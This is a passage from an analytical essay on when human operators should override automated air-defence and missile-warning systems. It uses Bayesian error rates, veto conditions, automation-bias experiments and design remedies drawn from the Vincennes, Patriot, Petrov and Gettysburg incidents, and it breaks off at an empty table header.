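Ding is right that the line between machine and human is arbitrary when explaining what caused an incident, but it is less so when describing a particular moment. The Vincennes tapes establish what altitude was available on the consoles when Rogers turned the key, regardless of who designed the consoles. The table needs only facts of this kind, and an investigator can use them to tell which kind of remedy to look for first.

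If the output was right and people went against it, investigators start with how the system presented the information and what people expected to see. If the output was wrong and people followed it, investigators have to find out why it was wrong and what other information could have exposed the error. For the Gettysburg, that means asking why the operators on watch did not know that IFF was failing, and for Flight 752, why nobody checked the radar against known traffic. Either investigation may trace the failure to the contractor, as Ding would expect.

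Blame does not match the cells of the classification. Rogers's superiors found that he had acted properly even though he had accurate altitude data, while the Navy condemned the decision of the Gettysburg's captain, whose equipment was failing. The captain left the ship about a month later, though the Washington Times notes that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause.

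Iran's investigators give two good reasons for separating the search for causes from the search for culprits. People who fear blame conceal what they know, and removing the person who erred leaves the causes of the error in place for the next person. The Canadian team accused Iran of ignoring the second point. In its view, Iran's final report focused on one operator's errors and did not explain decisions made far above him, including the decision to keep the airspace over Tehran open.

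## When a human override reduces error

Keeping airspace open during a conflict makes an air-defence crew's job harder, because every harmless aircraft could cause a false alarm. How far a crew should trust a warning depends on what else is flying as well as on how good the machine is.

### How often a "hostile" call is right

Suppose a machine watches N objects and makes a "hostile" call whenever it classifies one as a threat. Three numbers determine how often such calls are right. The prior, p, is the share of the objects that really are threats. The hit rate, h, is the share of threats that the machine calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless objects that it calls hostile. The pN threats produce hpN correct calls, and the (1 − p)N harmless objects produce f(1 − p)N wrong ones. The chance that a hostile call is right, P, is the number of correct calls divided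 by the number of all hostile calls:

P = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it often gives a much lower answer than people expect. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Some people, including doctors, answer 80% because they overlook how rare the disease is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

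Missiles over Iraq in 2003 were much rarer than that. The Defense Science Board compared nine ballistic missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. Suppose Patriot had detected all nine missiles and made a false call on 0.1% of the sorties. It would have made 41 false calls and nine true ones, so only 18% of its hostile calls would have been right. Patriot units fired at two friendly aircraft. With two false calls and nine true ones, 82% of the hostile calls would have been right, and the false-alarm rate would have been about one sortie in 20,000.

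The share of hostile calls that are correct depends as much on how many missiles are fired as on how accurate the machine is. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles during the same 41,000 sorties, 96% of hostile calls would have been correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews were trained to trust the software, which the Defense Science Board thought heavy missile attacks would require. That trust would have been justified under such attacks, but the Army sent the crews to a war in which almost everything in the sky was friendly.

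These figures are simplified. They count each sortie as one chance of a false call, though a flight might pass several batteries or none. With about 60 batteries in the field, the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Two wrong shots in, say, 2.5 million observations would be a rate of less than one in a million. The 82% would not change, because it depends only on the numbers of right and wrong calls. The nine missiles include only those that threatened areas Patriot was defending.

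A more serious problem is that the two shootdowns include only the false calls that ended in a launch. If the hundreds of false missile tracks that Riggs reported came to 200, only nine of 209 hostile calls (about 4%) were right, and crews held fire on 99% of the false ones. Not every false track would have come close to a decision to fire, so the 99% figure probably overstates how well the crews judged.

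### When to fire

Even a warning that is probably wrong may justify a shot. Let C_F be the cost of a wrong shot and C_M the cost of a missed attack. A crew that fires has a chance of 1 − P of hitting something harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − P)C_F. If it holds fire, its expected cost is P × C_M. Firing is the better choice when P × C_M is greater than (1 − P)C_F, which rearranges to:

P > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

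If the two errors are equally bad, the crew should fire when the threat is more likely than not to be real. If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold falls to 10%. With the 18% figure from the first example, firing would be right if a missed attack were more than about 4.6 times as bad as a wrong shot. That ratio is plausible for a ballistic missile, and the Defense Science Board mentions concern about chemical warheads.

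The formula assumes that a shot always stops a real attack and that the crew has to choose at once. Often the crew can wait for more information, and the choice then depends on how much harm the delay could do. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study that Brookings cites, argues for "tactical patience", in which forces accept more risk to an uncrewed system to get a better look at the target. This lowers C_M. If a missed attack would destroy a machine and not its operators, it might be only as bad as a wrong shot instead of nine times as bad, and the threshold for firing would rise from 10% to 50%.

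### When a veto helps

Now suppose that the system will fire on every hostile call unless a person vetoes it. A share e of the calls is wrong (so e is 1 − P). The person vetoes a share d of the wrong calls and a share w of the right ones. For each hostile call, the vetoes prevent e × d wrong shots on average and cause (1 − e) × w missed attacks. Errors fall only if the first number is larger, which means:

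d/w > (1 − e)/e

The person must therefore reject a larger share of the machine's wrong calls than of its right ones, and the better the machine, the higher the ratio between those shares has to be. The table shows the results if someone rejected half of the wrong calls and a tenth of the right ones, a ratio of 5.

| Share of hostile calls that are wrong | Ratio d/w needed | Wrong shots prevented per 1,000 calls | Missed attacks caused per 1,000 calls |
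|---|---|---|---|
| 82% (41 in 50) | 0.22 | 410 | 18 |
| 18% (2 in 11) | 4.5 | 91 | 82 |
| 1% | 99 | 5 | 99 |

If a machine is wrong 82% of the time, deciding by coin toss would produce fewer errors. A fairly discerning person, about five times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one, would barely reduce errors at the Patriot's rate of two wrong shots in 11 engagements. If the machine were wrong only 1% of the time, the same person would cause about 20 errors for every one prevented.

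Suppose a person ignores the machine's call and vetoes whenever they judge the object harmless. If they are right in a share a of cases, whether the object is hostile or harmless, then d is a and w is 1 − a. The condition reduces to a > 1 − e, so the person has to be right more often than the machine's hostile calls are. At the Patriot figures, that is more than 82% of the time.

The system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a difference that the combined 82% hides. All nine real missiles were ballistic, so nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, and a veto would have been justified only if the ratio exceeded 9. The Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile that American Patriots engaged. One case can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that the 82% was a poor guide for the crew that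 saw the anti-radiation symbol.

Counting errors also treats a wrong shot and a missed attack as equally bad. Weighting each by its cost gives:

d/w > ((1 − e) × C_M) / (e × C_F)

With the Patriot figures, the required ratio rises from 4.5 to 45 if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wrong shot. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a missed attack, the ratio falls to 0.45, and even indiscriminate vetoing would help.

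### Doubt in nuclear warning

The consequences of each possible mistake favoured doubt in Petrov's case. Dismissing a real attack would have deprived the leadership of about ten minutes of warning, while confirming a false one would have moved the Soviet Union closer to launching its own missiles.

Suppose that nine alerts in ten were real, a very generous estimate of the satellites' reliability, and that confirming a false alert was 100 times as bad as dismissing a real one. Overriding alerts would then reduce expected harm if the officer's rejection rate for false alerts was more than 0.09 times his rate for real ones. He could reject real alerts ten times as readily as false ones and still do less expected harm than an officer who confirmed everything. So Petrov did not have to be good at telling them apart, or confident that he had. He told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close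 to 100 percent" sure.

The factor of 100 is invented, and people could reasonably dispute it. The expected harm of confirming a false alert is the harm of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that the confirmation would lead to one, and Podvig thinks that chance was very small. Dismissing a real alert would be much more harmful for a country that had no radars to provide a second warning, or that planned to launch before the incoming missiles landed. On the figures above, dismissing every alert would also be better than confirming every alert. In practice, that would mean treating a satellite alert only as a reason to watch the radars.

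### What each crew had to go on

None of the people involved could have calculated these ratios at the time. The table compares factors that would have affected their chances of using a veto well. "Independent evidence" means anything that could have exposed the particular mistake, even if nobody used it.

| Incident | Decision window | Independent evidence | Prior expectation | Cost of waiting |
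|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About four minutes, with under one minute for the final decision | Altitude and Mode III reply on the ship's consoles; the view from USS Sides | An Iranian attack over the holiday weekend | A real attacker would have come within range of the ship |
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute, or under ten seconds according to Hawley | Almost none, without an IFF reply or a wider air picture | Missile attacks | A real missile could have destroyed the radar and killed the crew |
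| F/A-18, 2003 | Apparently seconds | Flight data on the console | Missile attacks, but also false tracks | A real missile could have hit the battery or the unit it was defending |
| Oko, 1983 | Up to 25 minutes before impact, of which Petrov used under five | Telescope pictures, then ground radar about ten minutes after his decision | A first strike with hundreds of missiles | Less warning for the Soviet leadership |

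Petrov had the most time to decide, but he recalled in an interview quoted by the AI Incident Database that, although no rule limited how long he could think, every second of delay used up time the leadership needed. Rogers, on the Vincennes, had known about the aircraft for nearly as long as Petrov took to decide. The time helped Petrov more because his crew used it to look at the pictures, while nobody advising Rogers checked the altitude.

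The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could best have checked the system's warning by waiting, but the Ministry of Defence found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on identifying false alarms. That training prepared them poorly to override the system when it was wrong.

The table omits the second radar that reported the F/A-18 because that radar may have shared the first one's fault. Before any radar call, the odds are nine missiles to 41,000 friendly flights. If a radar detects every missile and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of a missile by 1,000 after one hostile call, giving the 18% chance from the first example. A second call from a fully independent radar multiplies the odds by 1,000 again, raising the chance to more than 99%. If the second radar always repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance stays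 at 18%.

### Why the veto formula does not fit the Vincennes

Aegis gave the Vincennes crew no advice on what the aircraft was. People assigned the hostile labels, so the crew had no hostile classification from Aegis to override, and d and w have no values here. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) nevertheless gives the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

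The formula fits the Vincennes case better with the roles reversed, since the crew made the hostile call and the Aegis data could have served as the veto. Then e would be the share of such human calls that were wrong, and d/w would depend on how much more often a climb and a Mode III reply come from an airliner than from an attacker. Crowe and Crist disagreed on the related question of how much the false report of a descent had mattered.

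The crew also had reasons to set the prior high. According to the Department of Defense investigation, intelligence had warned of an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. An Iranian P-3 patrol plane was also in a good position to guide an attacker to the ship. But the warning covered a whole weekend, so it was weak evidence about any one aircraft. Even if an air attack had been certain, most of the aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas over those days could still have been harmless. Flight 655 was more suspicious than the others because it took off during a gun battle and flew towards the ships.

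### What experiments show about selective trust

Whether people can reach the ratios a veto needs is an empirical question. The 2026 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that is close to the veto condition. It requires that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and that they act on the difference.

#### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested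 or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

The study's comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier run of the same experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn carried out with 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The main results come from the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer themselves.

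| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the trials counted. The last row is more informative because it covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, background in AI, trust in AI and accuracy in practice. On this measure, cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI's wrong advice.

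The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still being tested (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public. Considering how well an adviser has been tested would be a good habit in real life, but it could not have improved the cadets' scores, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

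Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Horowitz and Kahn had found that people with a little background in AI relied on it too much, and that this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. But in the comparison with the cadets, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and nobody in either group was under attack.

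The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Random advice should have done that only about half the time. However, 702 people had five easier rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 trials with advice, almost as many as the 1,592 reported. The cadets' total matches in the same way. The counts therefore seem to include people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. If so, the study does not show how often people rejected good advice. The finding about wrong advice is safer, because anyone who switched to the AI's answer must have disagreed with it first.

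#### Separating the two mistakes

The study by von Felten and colleagues treats the two mistakes separately. Its 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then revise their own. Each participant did 60 cases with an AI trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 with one trained mostly on dengue. The experimenters chose the cases so that both AIs were right exactly half the time.

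With the balanced AI, participants who started with the right answer resisted wrong advice 58% of the time, and those who started with a wrong answer accepted correct advice 55% of the time. With the dengue-heavy AI, these rates were 75% and 12%. Taking the first rate as d and the second as 1 − w, the ratio d/w is about 1.3 for the balanced AI and 0.85 for the dengue-heavy one. Participants using the dengue-heavy AI therefore resisted wrong advice more often but were less selective, because they rejected most advice, right or wrong.

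These ratios cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. Over all cases the ratios would be higher, since people with any skill agree with correct advice more often than with wrong advice, and when they agree they have nothing to veto. Even so, 1.3 is far below 4.5. The dengue-heavy AI also influenced the participants who distrusted it. As the trials went on, they became more likely to guess dengue before seeing its advice.

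*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to the military cases. In a simulated drone mission, 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though the participants did not know this. On their own, participants were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%.

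These averages imply that participants gave up a right answer about 53% of the time and a wrong one about 72% of the time. They were therefore somewhat selective, with a d/w of about 1.7, which was enough to do better than always obeying the robot. Obeying it would have left them right in only 28% of the disagreements. They would have done much better still by ignoring it. The veto condition compares a human check with following the machine every time, so a check can meet the condition and still be worse than having no machine.

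Expertise only partly protects people from a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

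Accurate machines may make this problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. As a machine improves, a veto needs a higher ratio of d to w to be worth having, while the people holding it may become less likely to notice when the machine is wrong.

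## What each combination asks of design

If people check an accurate machine less carefully, designers can't count on them to catch its errors and have to make those errors easier to see. A change can reduce false alarms by helping a crew tell threats from harmless objects, which should also reduce misses, or by making the crew demand more evidence before firing, which will increase misses. The inquiries into these incidents recommended changes of both kinds.

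### Accurate data that people misread

The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude, but only as a number on their small screens. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe, in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense investigation, wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", which is close to what Jaffe had asked RCA for in the 1970s. An operator can mistake a distance for an altitude but is unlikely to mistake either number for the word "ascending". Flight 655 climbed at roughly 1,500 feet a minute over its last four minutes, so the display would have shown "ascending" throughout.

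The word's position would also matter. If it had appeared beside the airliner's symbol on a large screen, everyone could have seen that it contradicted the reports of a descent, even if those reports came from someone who had looked up the reused track number. Rogers might still have missed it, because he had set his own screen to show the gunboats.

After watching a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on an Aegis mock-up, Crowe thought that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the vital data belonged on the large screen. But someone has to choose the vital data beforehand. A screen that emphasized identity, distance and speed would have shown Rogers an approaching "F-14" but not that it was climbing.

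Fogarty also proposed making the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft, which has no such drawback. With this change, the supervisor would have received only the airliner's Mode III reply. A real F-14 would still have revealed its identity by replying from its own position, so the change should not make a crew more likely to miss one.

Crowe also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, particularly any that changed the situation just as the captain was about to fire. He accepted that nobody can double-check all the data in a battle, so the rule could cover only a few kinds of report. The investigation put the time between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds, which was enough for someone to read an altitude twice. But whoever confirms a report has to look at the data and not just listen to the same voice circuit. The air-warfare adviser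 was badly placed to do this because he was also handling radio traffic with the task force. Fogarty recommended relieving him of the radio work.

Some of Fogarty's proposals would have changed the crew's training and the air traffic they had to interpret. He suggested that live missile exercises include drones that flew like airliners and used civilian IFF codes, close to simulated attackers. He also wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before they crossed the Gulf, because a ship's crew was unlikely to see an aircraft at that height as a threat. The higher altitude would have made airliners look less like attackers without asking crews to take more risk. It would have been difficult for Flight 655, which was assigned 14,000 feet for its short flight to Dubai.

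The Secretary of Defense sent the recommendations to the Navy for action. The 1988 papers report no tests of them, so the case for them depends on how well each fits the errors the tapes revealed.

### Wrong classifications that people trust

The RAF board wanted Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles to match the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, applies the same lesson to NASAMS, an air-defence system Australia was introducing, and adds that intelligence staff would have to keep revising the criteria. If the intelligence is right, narrower criteria exclude only missiles the enemy doesn't have, but if it is wrong, the system may fail to recognise a real attack. The only anti-radiation missile that hit a Patriot battery in the 2003 incidents was an American AGM-88, which would not have been on a list of Iraqi weapons.

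A display that listed the criteria a track had met, and how narrowly, would help even where the criteria were too broad. For the Tornado, the list would have included the missing IFF reply, so the crew could have seen that their own unanswered query added nothing new. It would also have shown that the track began to fit a missile's profile only as the aircraft started to descend. The Cove argues that crews need to understand why a system makes a recommendation to know when to reject it.

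The same display could have made matters worse for the F/A-18. If Postol's guess is right, the false track closely resembled a ballistic missile, so it might have met every criterion easily. The crew would then have had a detailed, convincing explanation of a missile that did not exist.

#### Corridors and links

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing the air picture between systems and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. It also wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training.

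Corridors are more useful for identifying airliners when they take up less of the sky. Crowe noted that civilian air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf. Even if every airliner stayed inside them and attackers flew at random, finding an aircraft in a corridor would less than double the odds that it was an airliner. If corridors took up only 5% of the sky, the same finding would multiply the odds by 20. But this advantage disappears if an enemy learns where the corridors are and uses them too.

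Sharing the air picture is harder to exploit. According to The Cove, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF, so a battery with full data links could have seen that a friendly aircraft was flying with the supposed missile. The Defense Science Board expected much better links from MEADS, which was to replace Patriot by about 2015. DOT&E, which oversees the Pentagon's operational testing, reports that the Pentagon decided not to field MEADS and ended American involvement in its design and development in 2013.

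#### The later Patriot software

The Army's first major software revision after the war, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), came with a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters. If the centre worked well enough, it would take over the decision to fire from the two soldiers in the van. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The Vincennes crew misread their data in that kind of room, so a larger team with a fuller picture could still make mistakes. The centre also had to be quick, because a ballistic missile leaves little time.

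In the 2006 test, the unit still shot down too many simulated friendly aircraft, but the test could not show whether the new arrangement was an improvement. The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and Hawley's team thought this undermined any judgement of the software or the centre. Army evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided for. According to Hawley, the request to release the software still mostly ignored the human problems.

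Later versions had similar trouble. After testing PDB-6.5, DOT&E found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training. PDB-7, which the Army tested in 2012 and early 2013, did better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. Training was still inadequate for complex engagements, and the Army had made the problem worse by transferring many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy.

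The Defense Science Board had asked for training with "unbriefed surprises". In 2013 DOT&E was still asking the Army to launch test targets unannounced and to test Patriot in exercises with many different types of aircraft. It also wanted a flight test against a target imitating an anti-radiation missile, the weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. According to DOT&E, that request and the one for better training were still open in 2017.

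By 2018 the Army had PDB-8, which DOT&E says improved combat identification and Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4. DOT&E's report on the operational test is classified, so the public cannot tell whether PDB-8 shoots at fewer friendly aircraft.

#### Telling operators what goes wrong

Warning crews about known errors is easy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Skitka's students often obeyed a faulty aid even though the experimenters had told them the gauges were more reliable. The Patriot officers who refused to fire at fifteen missile symbols had just seen for themselves what the system could get wrong, and that seems to have been more persuasive than a warning.

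The content of the warning matters too, because a veto is effective only if the crew has reason to doubt some tracks more than others. A crew that knows only that Patriot makes mistakes may become as ready to reject real missiles as false ones. If several radars working close together do tend to cause false tracks, knowing this would give the crew a reason to be more suspicious of tracks that appear in those conditions.

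### False alerts

The year after Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently stationed a warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic, above a fixed point on the equator. Forden and colleagues explain that this gave the Soviet military two very different views of the American missile fields. Sunlight reflected off clouds towards one satellite would miss the other, so at least one view would always be free of reflections. They also mention later hardware and software changes to filter out such events.

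The benefit of a second satellite depends on what the operators do when the two disagree. Suppose each satellite detects 95% of real launches and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a false launch on a given night, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alert | Real launches detected | Chance of a false alert per night |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite alone | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
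| Either of two satellites | 99.75% | About 1 in 500 |
| Both satellites | 90.25% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Choosing between the last two rules trades misses against false alarms, but the trade-off is much better than with a single satellite. Requiring both roughly doubles the share of launches missed and makes false alerts a thousand times rarer. Operators can also treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, which neither rule allows for.

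The million-to-one figure depends on the errors being independent. A different viewing angle makes errors independent only if they depend on the angle. It would not help if a shared computer on the ground misread both signals, or if someone loaded a training tape, as someone did in the United States in 1979.

A second satellite with a different view also saves time, because it could confirm or contradict an alert almost at once. Waiting for the radars would have used up most of the extra warning that the satellites were meant to give. The other way to gain time is to build forces that can survive an attack, as the Soviet Union had chosen to do, so that leaders lose less by waiting.

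### Equipment that fails silently

After the loss of the Tornado, the head of RAF Strike Command added three recommendations to the board's own, two of which concerned IFF. One was to modify the aircraft so that every kind of IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. The other was to have a controller query each aircraft after take-off and make sure it answered. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on its recommendations was under way.

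The radio check is the better safeguard. A warning light indicates only the faults its designers connected to it, and the Tornado's crew probably saw no warning because their light did not cover the power failure. A successful query shows that the aircraft's transponder, the ground equipment and the codes all work together, even if nobody has anticipated every way they could fail. But the transponder may still fail after the check.

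A ship could test its own equipment in the same way by regularly querying an aircraft it knows is friendly. If the Gettysburg's screens had shown how long ago each identification system last recognised a known friendly aircraft, the new watch could have seen that "unknown" meant very little. The crew would still have needed other evidence to identify the jets, but they would have known to look for it.

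The Navy's announced repairs focus on the faults themselves. Senior officers told The War Zone and other reporters in December 2025 that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. They said work on the IFF software was continuing across the fleet, and that the Navy's surface-warfare training organisation had introduced 15 initiatives. The War Zone's account of the briefing includes no test results. The Gettysburg's displays had been leaving out replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode that Patriot has also adopted, so a new IFF mode still needs to be checked after it replaces an old one.

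Information about faults also has to reach people who can act on it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". The investigators wanted dozens of Navy units to receive their report, but according to Air Force Times, redactions in the public version leave the Navy's prevention plans partly unclear.

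### Should Aegis have said "probably civilian"?

Aegis held enough data for a person to have inferred that Flight 655 was an airliner. A program could have made the same inference and put "probably civilian" on the large screen, where the crew had put "F-14". This might have saved 290 people. It would also have made Aegis a system that classified aircraft, as Patriot did, instead of one that supplied measurements.

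The crew would soon have come to trust the label. Fogarty counted more than 1,000 commercial flights a week in the Gulf area. If a program correctly labelled 98% of them, a crew that tracked them all for six months would see more than 25,000 correct labels, and probably never a wrong one. An attacker could then exploit that trust by sending Mode III replies and staying inside an airway. One message attached to the US Department of Defense investigation has the subject line "Iranian aircraft mimics U.S. IFF squawks".

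The program would also leave about 520 airliners unlabelled over those six months. A crew used to seeing the label might take its absence as a sign of hostility, as the Gettysburg's crew did with a missing IFF reply. But if one attacker were also unlabelled, only one in 521 unlabelled aircraft would be a threat.

Flight 655 was late, more than three miles from the centre of its airway and silent on the radio. The crew counted all of this against it, and a program that applied the same tests could have withheld the label. But the program would have ignored the false Mode II reply, which never entered the main system's record of the track, and it would have registered the climb. The label would have depended on how the program's designers weighed these signs.

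The crew also might not have believed such a label. One officer called out that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him but still fired. The crew might have given a machine's label more weight than one voice in a noisy room, but then they would also have given it more weight when it was wrong.

A safer design would show the aircraft's climb, Mode III reply and position in the airway together beside its symbol, without adding a label such as "probably civilian". A label would be quicker to read, and the crew would still have to combine the three pieces of evidence under pressure, with less than a minute for the final decision. But an officer who sees the evidence can notice that two of the three are easy to fake, which a label would hide.

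The existing default label was also a judgement, though one made by a person. The standing order to mark every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" gave Flight 655 a hostile label before anyone knew anything else about it. General Crist said he would have the order corrected. A more neutral default should lead to fewer attacks on airliners, but it would also make a crew slower to recognise a real attacker, because it adds no information about any aircraft.

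### Which remedies reduce both errors?

The table compares the main remedies across the incidents. The judgements are rough because nobody has rerun the incidents with the changes in place.

| Remedy | Where it could have helped | Where it could have failed | Effect on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Tornado, Oko, Vincennes | F/A-18, if the second source shared the fault | Fewer, unless all sources must agree before anyone acts |
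| Visible trends | Vincennes, Flight 752; Tornado, if the crew had waited | F/A-18, if the track was false | Fewer |
| Equipment status | Gettysburg, Flight 752, Tornado | Oko, where checks found no fault | Little change |
| Criteria fitted to the theatre | Tornado | F/A-18, if the false track resembled an Iraqi missile | More if the intelligence is wrong |
| "Probably civilian" label | Perhaps the Vincennes | An attacker imitating an airliner | More |
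| Permission from higher command before firing | Tornado, F/A-18 | A real missile with seconds to impact | More |

The first three remedies are the best candidates for use everywhere, but none would have worked in every incident. A trend is accurate only if the data behind it are. For Flight 752, the false compass bearing did not affect the altitude data, so an "ascending" label would still have been correct. For the F/A-18, the trend might have shown a missile falling towards the battery.

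A status display can give false reassurance. Petrov's crew found no fault in their system, probably because the satellite was working and the clouds really were bright. A panel full of green lights would have made the alert look more credible. Status displays should therefore show what has been tested, and operators should not treat the absence of a known fault as evidence that the output is right.

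Independent evidence can catch the widest range of errors, but it costs the most. Adding an "ascending" label only requires changing a display, but getting a second view of Montana required a satellite. The evidence must also be independent of whatever caused the particular error. If the Patriot battery's radar data were wrong, better screens could not have reliably exposed the false track over Karbala. A different type of radar, such as one on an AWACS surveillance aircraft, might have shown a Navy jet and no missile. The Defense Science Board found that the links to pass such information between AWACS, Aegis and Patriot, and the means to match their tracks, were "simply not there".

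## How much authority to give the machine

Until such links exist, crews will sometimes have only incomplete or false information, and someone has to decide in advance whether the computer may fire based on it.

### Engagement modes

Commanders have nearly the same choices with Aegis and Patriot. The table is adapted from Kahn and colleagues. On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a rule that the crew switches on. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defence weapon.

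| What the computer does | What people do | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Identify each track and decide whether to fire | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Also identifies tracks | Decide whether to fire | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Automatic identification |
| Also picks out threats | Order each shot | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement |
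| Also fires at threats that meet set conditions | Stop a shot if they object | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement |

People hand over some authority well before the last row. Once the computer identifies tracks, the person who orders the shot relies on its identification. The drop-track doctrine takes tracks off the screen when they look like weather or other clutter, and if it removes a real missile by mistake, nobody can fire at it.

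The modes are more alike on paper than in use. A ship's crew can switch on the three identification doctrines separately. Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, according to Hawley, and gives operators few points at which to influence a shot. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly.

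When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991 they used it against Iraqi Scuds, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic engagement the default. The Army had not properly measured Patriot's success against Scuds, and even a proper measurement would not have shown that the computer could tell an aircraft from a missile.

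### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues compare the Navy and the Army to show that an organisation can build a bias for or against a machine into its routines. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty. The Army preferred automatic operation. Both services had disasters, so neither approach is safe in itself.

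The comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because it covers only one shootdown in 1988 and two in 2003, in different kinds of war, and nobody has counted the decisions that each service got right. The manual also came out three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so it may reflect lessons from the shootdown. Investigators of the 2024 Gettysburg incident faulted the ship's chain of command for relying too much on technology, which in this comparison is the Army's failing.

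Military guidance can favour human decisions without favouring restraint. The same manual told sailors who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply to "assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that obeys this still makes the decision by hand, but the manual's author has already made much of it for them. The standing order in the Gulf to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" had a similar effect.

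### The incidents replayed

Nobody has rerun these incidents with the authority moved. The outcomes that follow are inferences from what the inquiries and witnesses reported.

#### An automatic Aegis in 1988

The Vincennes's computer had the correct altitude and was not influenced by an expectation of attack. If the ship had been in automatic engagement, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, whether it fired would have depended on the conditions someone had entered.

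| Condition for firing | Result for Flight 655 | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
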